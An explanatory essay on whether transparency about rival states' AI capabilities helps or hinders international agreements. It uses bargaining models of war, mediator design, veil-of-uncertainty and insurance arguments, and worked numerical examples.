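# Does transparency about relative AI capabilities help or hinder agreement between states?

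## What transparency about AI capability means and what kinds of agreement are at stake

States that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may still want to agree on rules for it, because a serious accident in one country could harm people in all of them. They would have to negotiate without knowing much about each other's strength. A laboratory can run its best system for months before anyone outside hears of it, and a government may gain by exaggerating or hiding what its laboratories have. *Capability transparency* means that rivals have access to reliable information about each other's AI capabilities. Whether more transparency would make agreement easier is disputed.

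Suppose two states, A and B, are considering a cap on the computing power that either may use to train a single AI model. Each suspects the other of hiding its best systems. An independent institute that both governments trust has studied the two programmes and found that A leads by nine months. Should the institute publish this finding?

A diplomat who favours publication would argue that A and B both tend to overrate themselves, so each asks for terms the other will refuse. On this view, a trusted number would bring their demands closer together. A colleague could answer that ignorance keeps the two states negotiating. While neither knows who would win an unrestrained race, each has a reason to accept rules it could tolerate if it lost, and A would no longer have that reason once the number was published. Neither argument is obviously wrong, and much of the disagreement depends on what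 exactly the institute would disclose and what A and B are trying to agree about.

### Level, gap, rate and methods

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats openness as having several dimensions, so a developer can be open in one and closed in another. Four kinds of disclosure matter for agreements between states. The present *level* of capability is what a state's best systems can do now, such as how long a programming task they can finish without help. The *gap* is the difference between two states' levels, often expressed in months. The *expected rate of progress* is how quickly each side is expected to advance over the next year or two, and so whether the gap is expected to close or widen. The *methods* are what a developer used to reach its level: algorithms, source code, training data and the trained model itself.

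Level and gap are closely tied. If A publishes its own level and B publishes nothing, B can work out the gap but A cannot. If the institute publishes only the gap, each government can work out the other's level from its own. The two governments therefore learn as much from a published gap as they would from two published levels, while outsiders learn less. This assumes that each government knows its own level, which it may not where the leading developers are private companies. Bostrom expects openness about capabilities to make it easier for a government to see when to step in and take control of AI projects. A company might well consider this when the institute asks it for help.

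*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests that the United States and China should share the locations of their major AI data centres and updates on their internal capabilities. The updates would show a rival how capable the other state's AI is now. The data centre locations would reveal more about how fast those capabilities are likely to grow, because the computing power a state is installing now limits what it can train later.

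Disclosing methods, unlike disclosing a level, a gap or a rate, changes what a rival can build as well as what it believes, and so changes the gap itself. Bostrom argues on these grounds that openness about science and source code would tighten the race to the most advanced systems and leave the front-runner less room to pause for safety work. He is less sure about openness on capabilities and expected progress, whose effect he calls "mixed" because it could help societies oversee AI and adapt to it, but makes the race worse in some models.

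A test can show what a system does without revealing how, so achievements can become known while techniques stay secret. AI companies make this separation when they publish a model's test scores but keep its code and training recipe to themselves. The institute could therefore, in principle, report A's nine months without passing on anything that would shorten them. The separation is not perfect, since a laboratory that learns something is possible also learns that the search for it is worth funding. But it is clear enough to define capability transparency as covering the level, the gap and the rate, but not the methods.

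### Strength, compliance and common knowledge

*Compliance verification* is checking that a state keeps an agreement it has made. If A and B sign their cap, inspectors who count chips and read electricity meters might establish that B trained nothing above the limit. They could still have little idea how good B's models are, because two laboratories can get very different results from the same computing power. Likewise, a government can know that it leads by nine months without knowing whether its rival has started a forbidden training run.

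Much of the discussion of arms control concerns verification. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it. Transparency about AI capabilities mainly affects whether they are open to one.

In practice, inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue in a 2020 article that arms control is rare because it is hard to make a state's arming transparent enough to assure others of its compliance without threatening the state's security. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that states can also use monitoring information for military advantage, so better monitoring technology sometimes makes agreement harder. The overlap between monitoring and spying could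 be unusually large for AI. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI overlap so closely that monitoring would require access to both military and economic secrets. A state that intends to comply might therefore still refuse inspection to keep a rival from learning how strong or weak it is.

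Some proposals put capability transparency first and verification later. *The Closing Window* presents information exchange as a diplomatic foundation for a future verification regime, and as a way for states to judge whether a rival is approaching catastrophically dangerous systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts secure communication channels and information exchange before binding limits. That order makes sense if states become more willing to sign as they learn more about each other, which the second diplomat denies.

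It also matters whether each side knows what the other knows. Even if A's intelligence service found the same nine-month figure that the institute has, the talks would run differently than they would after the figure was published. Game theorists call a fact mutual knowledge when each party knows it, and *common knowledge* when each also knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

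The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a picnic. In the simplest case that shows it, two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped her face. Neither diner moves at the first ring. At the second, both reach for a napkin, because each has worked out that if her own face had been clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at the first ring. Neither could have worked this out without the announcement, even though both already knew that someone was messy.

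Two governments could be in the same position if spies on both sides have discovered that A is ahead, but neither government knows that the other has found out. B can keep demanding equal terms, and A cannot tell whether B is bluffing or believes the two are level. A may hold out, hoping B will learn that it is behind. Once the institute has published the number, B gains nothing by pretending not to know, because B knows that A knows B has seen it.

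If the institute presented its estimate to both governments together, the gap would become common knowledge between them without being disclosed to legislatures or third countries. But both governments would have to believe the estimate. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, whatever the technical reality. If B's leaders mistook an accurate estimate for A's propaganda, the two sides would disagree as much as before.

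### Kinds of agreement

A nine-month gap in AI capability matters a great deal to some agreements and hardly at all to others. It matters least to *incident notification*, under which each side warns the other of serious accidents involving AI. Both states want to avoid a crisis caused by a misread malfunction, whoever is ahead. The United States and China agreed on a channel for such warnings in September 2026, though Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would call for its use.

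*Shared testing practice* is an exchange of methods for testing whether a model is dangerous. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named it among the aims of the talks with China in November 2026. Relative position matters somewhat here, because the leading state will probably have met dangerous capabilities earlier and so has more to teach than to learn. Its choice of tests may also hint at what its own systems can do. Bostrom still regards openness about safety techniques as plainly good, provided it does not lead to too much openness of other kinds.

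*Limits on training or deployment* depend much more on the gap. A cap at the level A has already reached would stop A and let B catch up, while a cap far above both would constrain neither for now. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the incentives of states entering such an agreement may be sensitive to the distance between the leading state and the next. An article in *War on the Rocks*, a security policy magazine, argues that some nuclear agreements rested partly on accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for agreement.

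Some limits are less sensitive. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks mentions this. A leader could accept such a rule and keep its lead in building models. The rule would disadvantage any state that had counted on deciding faster than its enemy.

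Under a *division of benefits*, states agree in advance who gets what from advanced AI, whether income, access to models or a say in their use. Negotiations are then almost entirely about relative position, because A will want a reason to accept less than it could win alone. Such an agreement could still be very valuable. Bostrom argues that developers have less motive to put speed before safety if they expect to share fully in the benefits even if they lose the race.

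The steps that Washington and Beijing took in 2026 mostly belong to the kinds of agreement for which the gap in AI capability matters little. If a hotline succeeded, that would be weak evidence that they could agree on a cap, whether or not they had an estimate of which country leads.

### Outside options and the meaning of "helps"

Bargaining theory has exact terms for this dependence on relative position. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which also supplies the main argument for disclosure, the political scientist James Fearon imagines two states, A and B, dividing $100. If they fight instead of agreeing, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so a fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. That $30 is a state's *outside option*, what it expects to get without an agreement. The *bargaining range* is the set of terms that both states prefer to their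 outside options. Here, A gets between $30 and $70 and B gets the rest. The *surplus*, the total gain from agreeing, is 100 − (30 + 30) = $40, which equals the two states' combined cost of fighting.

Now put an unrestrained AI race in place of the fight, and let A's lead raise its chance of winning to 80 per cent. A's outside option becomes 0.8 × 100 − 20 = $60 and B's becomes 0.2 × 100 − 20 = $0. A's share must lie between $60 and $100, and the surplus is still $40. In this simple model the gap moves the bargaining range without shrinking it. A large lead leaves plenty of possible deals, but an equal split is no longer among them. (A real race may also be more dangerous when it is close, and then the surplus would change with the gap too.)

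Perry World House credits the economist Thomas Schelling with identifying the trade-off between the shared benefits of cooperation and each party's wish for the best terms. Nearly all the benefit of a hotline is shared, so states have little to haggle over, but haggling over how to divide benefits may make states less willing to agree.

The claim that transparency "helps" is incomplete, because it could mean that states become more likely to sign, that the terms become fairer, or that the agreement lasts longer. Suppose, with the same numbers, that A and B sign an equal split when neither knows A is ahead and both think their chances are even. They sign easily, and most people would call $50 each fair. If A later learns that its chance is 80 per cent, it can expect $60 from racing against $50 from the agreement, so it has a reason to leave. If the institute had published its findings before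 they signed, they might have agreed on $80 for A and $20 for B, or they might have quarrelled over the terms and signed nothing. Neither would gain by leaving the 80-20 agreement, though whether its terms are fair depends on whether fairness means equal shares or shares in proportion to strength.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI agreements that devices built into chips would help to enforce, measures an agreement's durability partly by how much the first state to defect would raise its probability of winning the race. An agreement is more stable when this increase is smaller and when the agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe more. But states act on their own estimates of the increase. A new estimate of the capability gap could therefore unsettle an agreement already in force if one party had underrated what it stood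 to gain by leaving, even if neither the terms nor either side's AI had changed.

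## The argument that transparency helps because hidden strength makes deals fail

The diplomat who wants the institute to publish its estimate is relying on an old explanation of war. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength" (quoted in Fearon). If two states both expect to win, each asks for a lot, and no settlement will satisfy both. If Blainey was right, a trusted measurement of their strength beforehand would often remove the reason to fight.

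Disagreement about who would win a fight can block a deal. In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100, and fighting would cost each of them $20. If both are certain of victory, each values a fight at $80, and $100 cannot cover both demands. If each puts its own chance of winning at 60 per cent, each wants at least $40, so a deal is still possible. If each puts it at 75 per cent, each wants at least $55, and there is no bargaining range. A bargaining range exists as long as the sum of the two estimates exceeds 100 per cent by less than the combined costs of fighting, which here are 40 per cent of the prize.

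### Why states do not simply compare notes

Fearon accepts that disagreement about strength can block a deal, but asks how rational governments could disagree. Blainey's answer was that they are not being rational, because leaders get carried away by national moods and avoid unwelcome facts. Military analysts may also reach different conclusions because war is too complicated for them to predict. Fearon treats both as failures of reasoning. Two fully rational governments with the same evidence would reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, each must know something the other does not.

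This private information cannot fully explain war, because a rational government would realise that its own estimate was incomplete. Both sides could gain by sharing what they know, agreeing on the odds and settling accordingly. Fearon concludes that the real cause of war is their wish for good terms, which stops them from doing so. A weak state can exaggerate its strength to win concessions, and a strong state may hide its strength so that its rival does not prepare. The motive for hiding strength matters a great deal for secret arming.

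Talking does not solve this problem. If A asks for less whenever B threatens to fight, B will make the threat whether or not it would fight, so A learns nothing from it. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already written to Germany's ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was sincere, but Germany had no way to distinguish it from bluster.

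Fearon's example of hidden strength is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own largely untested army. Russia refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because it assumed Japan was weaker and would have to settle for less. Most historians who have studied the case think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But Japan could not just announce that its army was good, since the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

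The British did have a fairly accurate picture of Japan's forces because they had recently become its allies, but the alliance also made them a poor choice of referee. Fearon's argument therefore supports transparency in the form of information that neither side can manipulate. More statements from the two governments would add little.

Fearon also corrects Blainey by pointing out that states can agree completely about their relative strength and still fight, if one misjudges how much the other wants to avoid war. An institute that measured AI capability would not tell one state how much danger or expense another was prepared to accept.

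### An offer made without knowing the rival's strength

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), the political scientists Slantchev and Tarar use a simple version of Fearon's model to show when hidden strength makes talks fail. In the model, one state makes a final offer, and the other accepts it or fights.

Suppose A and B are bargaining over a prize worth 100, and conflict reduces each side's payoff by 10. A makes the offer. B is either weak or strong, and only B knows which. In a conflict, A has a 0.7 chance of winning against a weak B and a 0.4 chance against a strong B. A weak B can therefore expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from conflict, and a strong B can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. An offer of 20 satisfies only a weak B, while an offer of 50 satisfies either type, assuming B accepts an offer equal to what it expects from conflict.

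If A offers 50, it keeps 50 for certain. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when B is weak. When B is strong, the talks fail and A gets 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. If *w* is the chance that B is weak, the low offer gets A 80*w* + 30(1 − *w*) = 30 + 50*w* on average. That is more than 50 when *w* is above 0.4, so A then risks the low offer.

At *w* = 0.5 the gamble is worth 55 to A, which is better than a safe 50. A therefore offers 20, and the talks fail half the time because B is strong half the time. A can knowingly risk conflict in this way without being foolish or aggressive. If the institute told A whether B was weak or strong, A would offer 20 to a weak B and 50 to a strong one, and both offers would succeed.

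At *w* = 0.3 the gamble is worth only 45, so A offers 50 and both kinds of B accept. Disclosure therefore has no failed talks to prevent. If the institute published its finding anyway, A would cut its offer to a weak B from 50 to 20.

| Chance that B is weak | A's offer without disclosure | How often talks fail without disclosure | A's average result, without and with disclosure | B's average result, without and with disclosure |
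|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | Half the time | 55, then 65 | 35, then 35 |
| 0.3 | 50 | Never | 50, then 59 | 50, then 41 |

B has the most obvious reason to resist disclosure when it is weak, and it resists hardest when A already treats it with caution. Its government might object, perhaps correctly, that inspections would expose military secrets, but it would have the same reason to object if it had no secrets worth stealing. B never gains from disclosure in this model. Even when disclosure prevents a conflict, A keeps everything the two states save by avoiding it, because A makes the only offer.

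That last result depends on A's bargaining power. If the two states shared the surplus equally once both knew B's strength, a strong B would get 60 and a weak B would get 30, so a strong B would want to prove its strength. Slantchev and Tarar acknowledge that when both states have some power to make offers, the gamble may or may not occur.

### Whether a better procedure could replace disclosure

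A final offer is a crude way to negotiate, and a mediator with a better procedure might avoid the failures while letting each state keep its secrets. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay examine all such procedures at once, using a result from economics called the revelation principle. It holds that a simple negotiation, in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie, can achieve anything a more complicated one can. So if no procedure of this simple kind can guarantee peace, a more complicated one can't either.

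They find that when war would do little damage and states are uncertain about each other's strength, nothing can guarantee peace if each state is free to reject the terms. Suppose each of two states is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong state beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, and equally strong states each win half the time. A strong state that does not know its rival's strength then expects to win 65 per cent of the time. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each state, a strong state must expect at least 55 from a deal to accept it. A mediator who always gets a deal cannot give strong states more than weak ones on average, because weak states would then claim to be strong. He would therefore have to offer both states at least 55, a total of 110, when the prize is worth only 100.

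He could do it with another 10 from outside, and Fey and Ramsay consider subsidies from a third country or an international organisation. He could also do it without help if conflict cost each side at least 15, because even strong states would then accept 50.

Uncertainty is easier to deal with when it is only about the costs of fighting. If both states know that their chances are even, each prefers 50 to a fight whatever its costs, so the mediator can propose an equal split without asking any questions. The institute's estimate would therefore supply the kind of information that negotiators find hardest to do without. This is a stronger argument for disclosure than the final-offer example, although it also weakens as conflict becomes more costly.

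### Can rational states fight because both are optimistic?

Fey and Ramsay nevertheless reject the explanation that Blainey made famous. In an earlier article, *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), they argue that two rational states cannot go to war simply because each expects to do well, and they illustrate this with a game of dice.

Suppose Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins. If either declines, nothing happens. Alice rolls a four and at first thinks the odds favour her. But Bob will reason the same way and decline with anything below a four, so if he agrees to play, she can at best tie. She should therefore decline with a four, and so should he. A five can then at best tie too, because only players with fives and sixes would still agree. That leaves only players with sixes, who would pay the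 fee for a certain tie, so nobody plays. Similarly, a state that sees its rival is willing to fight should conclude that the rival is stronger than it thought, or that it is itself weaker than it thought.

The argument depends on the assumptions that war happens only if both sides choose it and that either side can always choose a settlement instead. Fey and Ramsay set it up this way so that optimism on both sides is the only possible cause of war, which lets them test whether it is enough to cause one. They do not claim that all real crises fit these assumptions.

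Slantchev and Tarar answer that this setting lets one state impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. If A could always prevent a war by continuing to negotiate, it would never have to offer B anything, because B could not punish a refusal by fighting. In their own model, A is optimistic when it thinks B is probably weak, and B is optimistic when it is strong. Conflict occurs exactly when both are optimistic. In the example with *w* = 0.5, this happens when B is strong.

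Fey and Ramsay had already objected to models like this. They argued that once B refuses 20, A knows that B is strong and would gladly offer 50. A is therefore no longer optimistic when the conflict begins, and fights only because the model does not let it make another offer. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this objection holds only if there are just two kinds of B. If B might also be moderately strong, A can take a refusal as a sign of moderate strength, raise its offer slightly and still offer too little to keep a strong B from fighting.

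Fey and Ramsay (2011) reply in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that Slantchev and Tarar have not described mutual optimism. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, only B has private information, and A's so-called optimism is about whether B will accept its offer. If A also has even a little private information, the exact match between mutual optimism and war no longer holds. One optimistic state can be enough to start a war, and Fey and Ramsay compare the mistake of inferring mutual optimism from war to seeing a light on in an office that two students share and concluding that both must be in.

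Fey and Ramsay seem to have the stronger argument about what "mutual optimism" should mean, but the case for transparency does not depend on that definition. Neither pair denies that hidden information about strength can make negotiations fail, and it does so in the offer example whatever we call A's state of mind.

The dispute matters more for how an institute should disclose what it knows. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) shows that when both states are optimistic but at peace, giving full information to only one of them can cause a war. An extension of one of its examples shows why. Each state is equally likely to have a new weapon, a defence against it or neither. A state with the weapon beats a state with neither 90 per cent of the time but loses to a state with the defence 70 per cent of the time. All other contests are even. The states can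 keep an equal split worth 50 to each, or either can start a war that costs each of them 5.

Suppose both states have the defence. Averaging over the three kinds of rival, each estimates its chance of winning at 57 per cent, which makes war worth about 52. Despite this optimism, neither attacks. Each reasons that its decision matters only if its rival is holding back. A rival with the weapon would attack, so a rival that holds back must be one of the other two kinds, and against those the chance of winning is only even.

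Suppose only one of them receives a full report on the other. It would no longer attack a rival that had the defence, even if it had the weapon, so its restraint stops being evidence that it lacks the weapon. The uninformed state returns to its estimate of 57 per cent and attacks, and two evenly matched states go to war. If each had received a report on the other, they would have known that the odds were even and kept the peace. The terms of peace are fixed in this example, so the informed state cannot prevent the attack by offering its rival a little more. The example is still a reason for the institute to brief A and B together.

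All of this assumes that governments reason as carefully as Alice and Bob. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) shows what happens if they do not connect a rival's strength with their own chances of winning. Suppose two states each have resources of either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. The winner of a war takes everything, and a rich state beats a poor one 80 per cent of the time. Leaving aside the costs of fighting, war is worth 90 to a rich state, because it has a 50 per cent chance of winning 200 against a rich rival and an 80 per cent chance of keeping its 100 against a poor one. A careless rich state instead multiplies its average chance of winning, 65 per cent, by the average prize of 150 and gets 97.5. This estimate is too high because it ignores the fact that the prize is larger when the rival is harder to beat. The paper proves that this mistake always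 makes war look better than it is, provided that stronger rivals are harder to beat and more profitable to defeat.

Governments that make such mistakes would probably gain more from a published estimate than rational governments would, because they would have less to work out for themselves. Blainey's explanation may therefore be most accurate for the kind of government he had in mind.

### From war to an AI race

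The offer example applies to AI if we replace war with an unrestrained race. The prize of 100 is the value of leading in advanced AI, and each state expects to lose 10 to accidents and wasteful spending if they race. B is strong if its laboratories have a much better system than anyone outside knows.

Suppose A proposes a treaty that gives B a fifth of the computing power the two countries allow for training large models. B's negotiators refuse and hint that their laboratories are further ahead than A believes. A has heard such hints before and assumes B is bluffing. If the hints are true, the talks collapse and both states race, though both would have preferred a treaty more generous to B. The institute could have prevented this by confirming what B's system can do.

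In the model, A gambles when the chance that B is weak exceeds *C* / (*C* + *D*), where *C* is the combined cost of conflict and *D* is the difference between what a strong B and a weak B could expect to take by force. In the example, this threshold is 20 / (20 + 30) = 0.4.

If both governments thought that racing would cost each of them 25 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 50 / (50 + 30), or about 0.63. At *w* = 0.5, A would then make an offer that even a strong B would accept, and the talks would succeed without any disclosure. Evidence that racing is dangerous could therefore save the same negotiations as evidence about who is ahead. Greater uncertainty about B's strength lowers the threshold. If racing still costs each side 10 but B's chance of winning might be as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.8, *D* rises to 60 and A gambles whenever *w* exceeds 0.25.

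Capability transparency should therefore lead to the most additional agreements between governments that know little about each other and are not very afraid of racing. If both governments are already very afraid of a race, transparency will mostly change the terms of their agreement. Its effect depends on how harmful governments believe a race would be, and they could easily underestimate the harm.

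The numbers are less reliable for a race than for a war. After a failed negotiation, A can watch B release a better model and return the next year with a better offer, so a refusal may only delay agreement. That helps little if the race is short or an accident happens in the meantime. The bargaining model also treats the losses from racing as fixed, but publishing the gap might lead the two states to race more or less recklessly. Disclosure does not solve the commitment problem, Fearon's other main explanation of war, in which a state refuses good terms because it expects its rival to become strong enough to break them.

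### Whether there is anything to divide

A more basic objection is that a race for a decisive technology produces nothing states can share. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) argue in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the rewards could be so large, and the shift in power so sudden, that it makes little sense to treat the race as Fearon-style bargaining over shares of a pie. They cite Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". If the world can have only one ruler, it is unclear what an offer of 20 or 50 out of 100 would mean.

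One reply is that Fearon's model already assumes that the winner of a war takes everything. Only the peaceful alternative has to be divisible, and states can often make it so by paying each other, linking one issue to another or drawing lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without fighting. Fearon admits that this does not always work in practice. Before the Franco-Prussian War, for example, probably nobody thought of having the rival candidates for the Spanish throne take turns. But he attributes this to political convention rather than to the throne being inherently indivisible.

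A better reply uses Emery-Xu and colleagues' own model. Each state in it has a level of research capability and decides how much to invest in safety. Safety investment slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus that investment. Its chance of winning depends only on the difference between its performance and its rival's. The probability that the technology works without causing a disaster that ruins both states equals the winner's safety investment.

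If both states raise their safety investment by the same amount, the difference in performance does not change, so each has the same chance of winning as before and a disaster becomes less likely. Suppose A has an 80 per cent chance of winning, both states have set safety at 0.6, and the loser gets nothing even if the technology works. With a prize of 100, A can expect 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 = 48 and B can expect 12. If both raise safety to 1, A can expect 80 and B can expect 20. Both gain without sharing the technology or its profits. The gains are larger if the loser also benefits from its rival's safe success, as it does in the model whenever enmity is below its maximum.

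The states in this example are bargaining over how carefully to race, which they can adjust in small steps. A could agree to slightly longer safety tests than B, which would improve B's odds of winning a little, or B could agree to the longer tests instead. Hidden strength would then matter just as it does in Fearon's model, because if B had a secret breakthrough, it would refuse terms that looked fair to everyone else. The objection is more convincing against a promise by the winner to share its gains, since a state that ruled the world would have little reason to keep that promise.

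But states may be unable to adjust terms that are divisible in principle. In the offer example with *w* = 0.5, suppose domestic politics in both countries rules out everything except an equal cap, worth 50 to each side. If A does not know which B it faces, it expects 45 from a race (the average of 60 against a weak B and 30 against a strong one), so it signs. If the institute reveals that B is weak, A expects 60 from racing and refuses. Flexible terms would still leave room for a deal, but when terms are rigid, disclosure prevents the only one available.

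## The argument that transparency hinders because states compromise while none knows who will win

The diplomat who wants the institute to keep its estimate private cites the rigidity of treaty terms, but also argues more broadly that states will only accept rules fair to the loser while none of them knows who will lose.

### Rules chosen before anyone knows whom they will favour

The idea comes from the study of constitutions, and *The Reason of Rules* (1985), by the economists Brennan and Buchanan, is one of its main texts. They distinguish the rules of a society from the outcomes people reach under them, and look for rules under which people can live together even if they stay selfish. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, an essay on the book, explains that people who would quarrel over outcomes might still agree on rules. Nobody can be sure how a rule will affect their own position, so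 more people can accept it. The essay leaves open whether this uncertainty is enough for everyone to agree.

Buchanan's standard example, according to Econlib, is the law on who pays for accidents. Someone choosing a liability rule may know a lot about herself, but she doesn't know whether she will cause an accident or suffer one. Almost everyone else is equally unsure, so a sensible rule could win nearly unanimous support.

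Buchanan relies on uncertainty that people really have, whereas the philosopher John Rawls's better-known "veil of ignorance" is imagined. As Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) explains, Rawls asks people to choose principles of justice as if they knew nothing about their own characteristics, so that they cannot rig the principles in their own favour. The difference matters for diplomacy because no government will pretend not to know its own strength.

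The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to states. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he asks why states manage to build institutions for some cross-border problems but not for seemingly similar ones. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he describes a *veil of uncertainty*, which arises when participants cannot easily predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time.

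States can find it harder to predict who will benefit from an agreement if it lasts a long time. Vermeule (2001), writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, observes that if a decision will matter for long enough, the people making it may be unable to tell whose interests they would want to favour. A one-year cap on training would not create this uncertainty for A, which has a nine-month lead and could easily work out what it would lose. Rules meant to last thirty years might, since few people would be confident about who will lead in AI by then.

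### What early news does to insurance

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty* (2026), a paper from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, compares agreements of this kind to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house, but not after it strikes.

Suppose the winner of an AI race takes a prize of 100 and the loser gets nothing. Each state values a share of the prize at the square root of the share's size, so the whole prize is worth 10, half is worth about 7.07 and a quarter is worth 5. The states are averse to risk because the first quarter is worth as much to them as the other three combined. If state A wins with probability *p*, a race is worth 10*p* to A on average, as much as a guaranteed share of 100*p*². For state B, it is worth as much as a guaranteed share of 100(1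 − *p*)². The surplus from a deal is what remains of the prize after each state receives its guaranteed equivalent, which is 200*p*(1 − *p*).

| A's chance of winning | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Surplus | Will A accept an equal split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 49 | 9 | 42 | Yes, narrowly |
| 0.8 | 64 | 4 | 32 | No |
| 0.9 | 81 | 1 | 18 | No |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | No |

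A refuses an equal split once its chance of winning exceeds about 0.71. An unequal deal remains possible until A is certain to win, although B could get at most 19 when A's chance is 0.9. Learning the odds can therefore rule out an equal split long before it rules out every deal.

In Fearon's example the surplus was the cost of fighting, which stayed the same however strong A became. Here racing costs nothing, and the whole surplus comes from removing a risk that both states dislike. If they valued each share in proportion to its size, the surplus would be zero at every value of *p*, and not knowing who will win would give them no reason to agree. So this part of the argument depends on governments being risk-averse.

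It also matters whether states sign before or after they learn who is likely to win. Suppose A and B think their chances are even, but the institute has a sealed report showing that one of them has a 90 per cent chance of winning. If they sign an equal split before opening it, each gets 50. If they open it first and then divide the surplus equally, the leader gets 90 and the laggard gets 10. Before they open it, an even chance of 90 or 10 is worth only as much to each of them as a guaranteed 40. If domestic politics rules out everything but an equal split, the leader will refuse it after seeing the report and they will race, a prospect worth 25 to each before they open it. Both governments would therefore want to sign first, although neither knows which of them is likely to win.

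### Who gains, and how much there is to gain

Not all knowledge does this kind of damage, as an example from environmental diplomacy shows. Suppose three countries are considering a treaty that requires each to cut pollution at a cost of 10 and takes effect only if all three join. Scientists know that it will bring two of the countries benefits of 20 each and the third a benefit of 5, but not yet which country is which. Each country expects a benefit of 15 on average, so all three sign. If the scientists identify the third country before the countries sign, it refuses to pay 10 for a benefit of 5, and the treaty fails. The other two could rescue the treaty by paying the third country 3 each, which would leave all three better off than without a treaty.

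Now suppose the countries will all benefit equally, but nobody knows whether the benefit will be 8 each or 22 each. They would sign without knowing, because the average is again 15. If they learn the benefit first, they will rightly refuse to sign when it is 8 and will sign when it is 22, which raises their average gain from 5 to 6.

So learning how benefits will be divided, but not learning about benefits all parties share, can destroy a worthwhile treaty if the parties cannot compensate each other. An estimate of the gap between A and B is mostly information about the division. A finding about how likely advanced AI is to escape everyone's control would mostly concern shared benefits, so the diplomat who objects to publishing the nine-month gap would have no reason to object to publishing that finding.

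### Deals before an AI breakthrough

Forethought applies the insurance argument to the United States and China, imagining that they negotiate before an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development and one side could gain a decisive advantage. In its example, a state with that advantage ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1. Each state values every tenfold increase in its resources equally. At even odds, each would therefore value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, far less than the 5,000 it would get from an equal split.

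The surplus is 98 per cent of all resources at even odds, about 60 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and under 9 per cent at 99 per cent. Both sides prefer an equal split to a race until one has about a 92 per cent chance of winning. That threshold was 71 per cent in the square-root example, where the states were less averse to risk, and it would be 50 per cent for states that don't mind risk. A government that mostly fears ruin would accept equal terms even when it was well ahead, while one that wants to dominate might refuse them as soon as it had a slight lead.

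Forethought also argues that both sides should want to deal early, even if one is already ahead. News can push the odds towards certainty or away from it, but the surplus falls more in the first case than it rises in the second, so on average it shrinks. Using Forethought's figures, suppose A has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the institute's report will change this to either 70 or 90 per cent, with equal probability. If the two states always divide the surplus equally, A gets about 58 per cent of all resources by signing today, but either 53 or 70 per cent by waiting, an average of about 61. A therefore has a reason to wait for the report. B could remove that reason by offering A 62 per cent today. B would then be sure of 38 per cent, which it prefers to an even chance of 47 or 30.

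In this case the leader wants the institute to publish. This reverses the final-offer example, where a state suspected of weakness resisted disclosure to keep the benefit of the doubt. B could ask for a delay simply because the side that is behind benefits more from uncertainty.

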